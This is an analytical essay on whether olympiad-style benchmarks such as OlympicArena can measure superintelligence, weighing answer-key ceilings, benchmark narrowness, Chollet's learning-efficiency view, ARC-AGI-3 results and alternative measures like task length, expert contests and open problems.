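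Contest scores probably predict research best in mathematics. Proofs are written arguments in both contests and research, and Lean can check many of them without an expert. This lets a model try an idea, find out whether it works and try again thousands of times, both in training and on the problem itself. A chemist may wait weeks for the result of one experiment, and a failure may mean that the idea was wrong or just that the sample was impure. The ten months from gold medals to the unit distance result are therefore a poor guide to how soon a model with nearly full marks on a chemistry theory paper will make important discoveries in the field.

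## Whether a test with known answers can register superintelligence

Olympiad problems are appealing partly because people have already solved them, so a grader only has to compare the model's answer with the official one, whereas a chemist with a new idea has no answer key. But grading this way may stop the test from registering ability beyond that of the people who wrote the answers.

### The case for the claim

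Bostrom defines superintelligence as outdoing the best people in practically every field, so it has to include hard reasoning across the sciences. Olympiad papers supply thousands of problems that require such reasoning, at almost no cost. Huang and colleagues call these problems "ideal" for evaluating it because they think scientific discovery is similarly complex and also mixes fields.

In *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (2025), Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong ranked 37 Chinese and American models. They described olympiad-level reasoning as a "stringent test" of whether a model has genuine "intelligence". Three former members of olympiad training teams marked the models' solutions to mathematics problems.

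The group's own results don't fit the claim very well. On a second test, of text and images combined, GPT-4.1 came second of 32 models with 90 points, but it scored 11 on the olympiad problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the olympiad problems and joint 22nd on the other test. The two tests seem to measure partly different abilities. If olympiad reasoning did reveal genuine intelligence, we would have to accept that a model with very little of it was nearly the best at interpreting text and images together.

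The idea that a shared test speeds up research has better support, some of it from critics of general benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces today's benchmarks to the Common Task Framework, which IBM and the US defence agency DARPA promoted from the mid-1980s for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained on the same public data and attempted the same task, and a referee scored their results. Researchers who used to get new results about twice a year could now test an idea every hour. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) likewise calls benchmarks a major driver of progress, since every team faces the same test and can repeat it easily.

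Unlike speech recognition and translation, though, solving last year's physics olympiad isn't useful in itself, so an olympiad target is worthwhile only if the methods for reaching it are useful elsewhere. Reasoning models are a good example. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that developers first built and debugged them on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and that they now work well in many other fields. This supports the reasoning behind OlympicArena, but it doesn't show that the benchmark itself sped anything up, because developers had plenty of other problems to practise on.

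Mathematics has also changed some people's minds about how close superintelligence is. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument starts from the speed of progress. Two years after models had struggled with high-school competitions, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are best at. A lab mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training more efficient, and it can find out by experiment, without new theory. Models that try huge numbers of ideas and borrow from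 neighbouring fields should therefore do well at AI research, and better AI research would improve AI at everything else.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. This seems right about much of the everyday work in AI labs, but that kind of work may not be enough to reach superintelligence, because the remaining obstacles may be ones that nobody yet knows how to turn into a measurable problem.

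Patel's change of mind is also weaker support for olympiad tests than it looks. It came in the three months before November 2026, more than a year after the gold-level scores, and followed a run of results on previously unsolved problems. Anyone who watched only olympiad scores would have missed most of the evidence that persuaded Patel. Patel still calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do a video editor's job.

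Other informed people have drawn different conclusions from the same progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

### Where the answer key stops

Suppose three candidates take a physics exam. One is the best living physicist, one is slightly better, and one could do a century of physics in an afternoon. All three get the same score, full marks, because the exam contains no problem that the best living physicist can't solve.

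A perfect score on an exam that covers enough subjects would beat any individual. Nobody could answer every question correctly in all seven OlympicArena subjects, still less on Humanity's Last Exam, which has questions from nearly a thousand contributors. But Bostrom compares superintelligence with the best human brains in each field, and an expert in the field already knew the answer to each question. A perfect score would match a large group of specialists, each working on their own questions.

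Candidates who know more than the examiners may even lose marks, because the answer key can contain a mistaken belief that experts share. Careful review by the same experts would catch misprints and slips in the key, but not a mistake they all believe.

One reply is that testers can still compare speed, cost and breadth once models score full marks. A model that finishes a five-hour physics paper perfectly in two minutes is 150 times as fast as a student who needs the full time. In research, such speed can lead to new results, because a fast system can try thousands of problems. But speed on solved problems is only indirect evidence of ability on harder ones. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than any mathematician, yet more speed would not let it prove a theorem. Breadth is more convincing, because people have to specialise. A model that equalled the best specialists in every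 field would be unlike any person, though it would still only equal each specialist in their own field.

Examiners can know an answer without having worked it out. If someone multiplies two secret thousand-digit prime numbers and publishes the product, that person knows the factors, but no published method could recover them from the product in a useful amount of time. Anyone who did recover them would have outperformed the examiner, who could still check the answer. Answers can also come from measurement. In CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, organisers use structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold showed its superhuman skill there on questions with known answers.

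Patel suggests a third way: training a model only on text written before 1700 and seeing how fast it works out general relativity. The answer is known today but would be absent from the training data. Success would be extraordinary, since Einstein had two more centuries of mathematics and physics to build on. The test would be hard to run because far less text survives from before 1700 than models normally train on, and a single later document in the training data could spoil it.

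A test with known answers can in principle register superhuman ability, but marks on Olympiad problems alone can't show it, because the official answers come from people who solved the problems with the methods available to contestants.

### Finite tests and general ability

Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for general ability cannot be as comprehensive as claimed, because any set of test data is specific, finite and tied to the circumstances in which people made it. They compare these benchmarks to a museum that Grover visits in a *Sesame Street* book, which supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, but its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads to the outside world.

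Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers described as a general test of language understanding. They say that such a test should take its tasks from a theory of the ability, or at least choose them systematically, but the tasks they found looked more like "samples of convenience". They cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that an older collection led researchers to compete at classifying irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

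OlympicArena has the same weakness. Its team used contest papers that were easy to get and didn't base the selection on a theory of what a superintelligence would have to do. The benchmark doesn't test law, persuasion, engineering design or running an organisation.

That the test is finite is the weaker part of the objection, since every exam is. A driving test covers a few streets, and people accept it as evidence about other streets. With 9,977 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error for a random sample is

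$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{9977}} \approx 0.005,$$

or half a percentage point. That would be ample precision if the problems were a random sample of all intellectual work. But they are a sample of old contest papers, and adding another 100,000 of these would tell researchers more and more exactly how well a model does on contest papers.

The best reply to Raji and colleagues is that scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a good result on one test is some evidence about the others, even if the tests were poorly designed. Heavy training for contests could weaken that link. Raji and colleagues object to presenting benchmarks as measures of general ability, though they don't deny that benchmarks are useful. A benchmark whose title mentions superintelligence is more open to that objection than most.

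"Humanity's Last Exam" (Phan et al.) states that a high score on its benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do autonomous research or has reached AGI.

### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet's objection would apply even to a test that covered every known subject. A person's skill at chess is evidence of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general ability. A chess program, however, may have got its skill from its programmers or from millions of games. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a particular task, so that skill doesn't show how well the system would cope with a task it wasn't prepared for.

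Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The full definition uses the mathematics of information, but its core is roughly an average, over a range of tasks, of

$$\frac{\text{skill gained} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Suppose two systems with hardly any prior knowledge reach the same skill at the same game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10,000. If everything else is equal, the first is about 100 times as intelligent at that task. An olympiad score measures only the skill, not the prior knowledge and practice needed to reach it.

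The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of this paper, are meant to keep the denominator small by using puzzles that need very little knowledge. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of handmade turn-based games with no instructions and no stated rules or goal. The player has to explore each game, work out what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on harder levels. At its release in March, people could solve all the games and the best AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the tests.

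In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at these games even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. The contrast seemed to illustrate Chollet's point, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the official setup, under which the model lost its earlier reasoning as it played. When OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and compress long histories, its score tripled.

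Later models improved much more. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and for companies' own settings, which preserve the model's reasoning. The GPT-6 figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher Fable score is from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Standard setup | Company's settings |
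|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores on a test for what AI still lacked thus rose from almost zero to full marks in less than eight months. Models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. Developers may also have trained them on many similar games, in which case the models would again have gained skill through training, this time at the genre rather than at a single game. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones. How much each explanation contributed can't be determined from the scores.

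GPT-6.2 Astra's score also changes by 30 points depending on how it stores its past reasoning. People play with their memories intact, so the higher score may be fairer to compare with theirs, while the standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models.

Some researchers doubt the definition itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

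Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also poses a problem, because it depends on how well a system performs, not on how little data it needed. A machine that had read everything and outperformed every scientist would qualify, however inefficient its training. Chollet's point still applies, because scientists regularly meet questions that nobody has prepared them for, and a system that couldn't learn from a surprising experiment would not outperform them for long. But learning efficiency would then matter as a means to good research, and evaluators could test the research directly.

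ARC-AGI-3 has a lower ceiling than an olympiad as a test for superhuman ability, since ordinary people can solve the games. Counting moves raises that ceiling a little. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but this compares it only with a typical tester, and every game has a shortest solution that no player can beat.

### What the objections do to the four readings

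Most of these problems matter little if an olympiad benchmark is meant only as a target for developers. The danger is that developers will specialise their models for the test. Chollet notes that winning models in data science competitions are often so tailored to the contest that nobody can use them on the real version of the problem. A target also stops being useful once developers have hit it, as they have with several olympiads.

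The objections count more against treating a score as a signal. Raji and colleagues and Chollet both give reasons why a score might rise without AI getting any closer to superintelligence, and the answer key caps the score at full marks, after which it can't signal further progress. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is approaching superintelligence. If a big jump in scores is 80% likely when AI is approaching it and 40% likely when it isn't, seeing that jump should raise the estimate to 33%. If another set of full marks is 99% likely in the first case and 95% likely in the second, seeing it should raise the original 20% only to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they fairly illustrate the difference between the rise to gold level in 2025 and one more perfect score in 2026.

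Most of the objections concern what a pass would prove, so they barely affect the view that superintelligence requires a high score. Besides the allowance for faulty exam papers, that view needs one small correction, because a very fast learner that had never studied chemistry would fail a chemistry paper on the first day. On Bostrom's definition it wouldn't yet be a superintelligence, though it might soon become one. But requiring a high score no longer rules out much, since the best systems pass in mathematics and programming and nearly pass in physics theory.

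Any one of the three objections defeats the claim that a high score proves superintelligence. A model could get full marks and still be exactly as good as the experts, be poor at everything outside the test, or have acquired its skill through training. The reply about speed, cost and breadth doesn't support the claim, because those comparisons would use evidence that the score leaves out.

### Measures that could go past human level

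Researchers have proposed several other ways to follow progress. They differ in how far up the scale each can measure.

| Measure | A recent result | The most it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive profile | GPT-5, 57% (2025) | the range of a well-educated adult |
| Length of tasks | a working day or more, in software | the longest task that anyone can time |
| Contests against experts | 12 problems solved to the best team's 11 (2025) | any margin over the opponents |
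| Open problems | GPT-6 Astra, 2 of 68 Erdős problems | success where experts have failed |

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a cognitive profile that exposes gaps much better than an olympiad does. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so brilliant mathematics can't make up for weaknesses elsewhere. But a system that scored 100% could be anywhere from the level of a well-educated adult to far beyond the best scientists.

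Task length looks more open-ended. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at CBMM, a brain and AI research centre at MIT, gave a doubling time of about seven months and extrapolated to a full day of intellectual work in early 2027. By late 2026, models were ahead of that forecast on software tasks. With a seven-month doubling time, going from an eight-hour day to a 2,000-hour working year would take eight more doublings, or nearly five years.

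The scale has problems before it reaches superintelligence. Someone has to spend a year on a task to establish that it takes a year, and the First Proof problems showed that the time people need is an unreliable guide to how hard a task is for models. Tasks that no human can complete would be the clearest evidence of superhuman ability, but the scale can't include them because they have no human completion time.

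Contests don't have that limit, because the opponent sets the standard. Chollet calls this method peer confrontation and notes that it is the preferred one for games such as chess. Chess players have ratings, and under the usual Elo formula a player who is $d$ points ahead should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A program 400 points above the best human scores 91% against that person, and one 800 points above scores 99%. If the two programs play each other, the stronger again scores 91%. Ratings can therefore separate systems long after people have stopped being able to compete with any of them.

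Science is harder to turn into a head-to-head contest. One could give a model and a team of leading chemists the same budget and ask both to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, or to find a better catalyst by a deadline. This would also test the model against the stricter definition of superintelligence, which requires an AI to outperform human experts working together. But such contests would be slow and expensive, and the results so far come mainly from programming and other competitions for students.

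Open problems have the clearest advantage over olympiads because they have no answer key, yet a grader can often check a solution. Epoch AI built the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems on this principle. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* explains that the benchmark tests models on meaningful unsolved research questions.

A solution to an open problem shows that a model did something no one had done before. It doesn't quite show that no one could have, because some problems stay open for lack of interest and the best mathematicians have limited time. To get closer to measuring superhuman ability, researchers could choose problems that many experts had seriously attempted, and compare the number that models solve each year with the number that people solve. This method works best in mathematics. Faster algorithms are also fairly easy to check, but testing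 a new theory of ageing might take decades of experiments.

In its slides, the *OlympicArena* team suggests moving on to real-world tasks and names two benchmarks, SWE-bench for software and MLAgentBench for machine-learning research. These are closer to work that people want done. Such tests can still reveal weaknesses that olympiads no longer reveal, as Hong's results on Epoch AI's own work showed. But a model that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee would only match a competent member of staff.

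All these measures start with an already defined task, so none of them answers Ord's objection. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is supposed to answer it. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release the test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The difficulty will be grading those ideas. A grader can check a proof without having thought of it, but mathematicians took decades to find out how useful group theory was.
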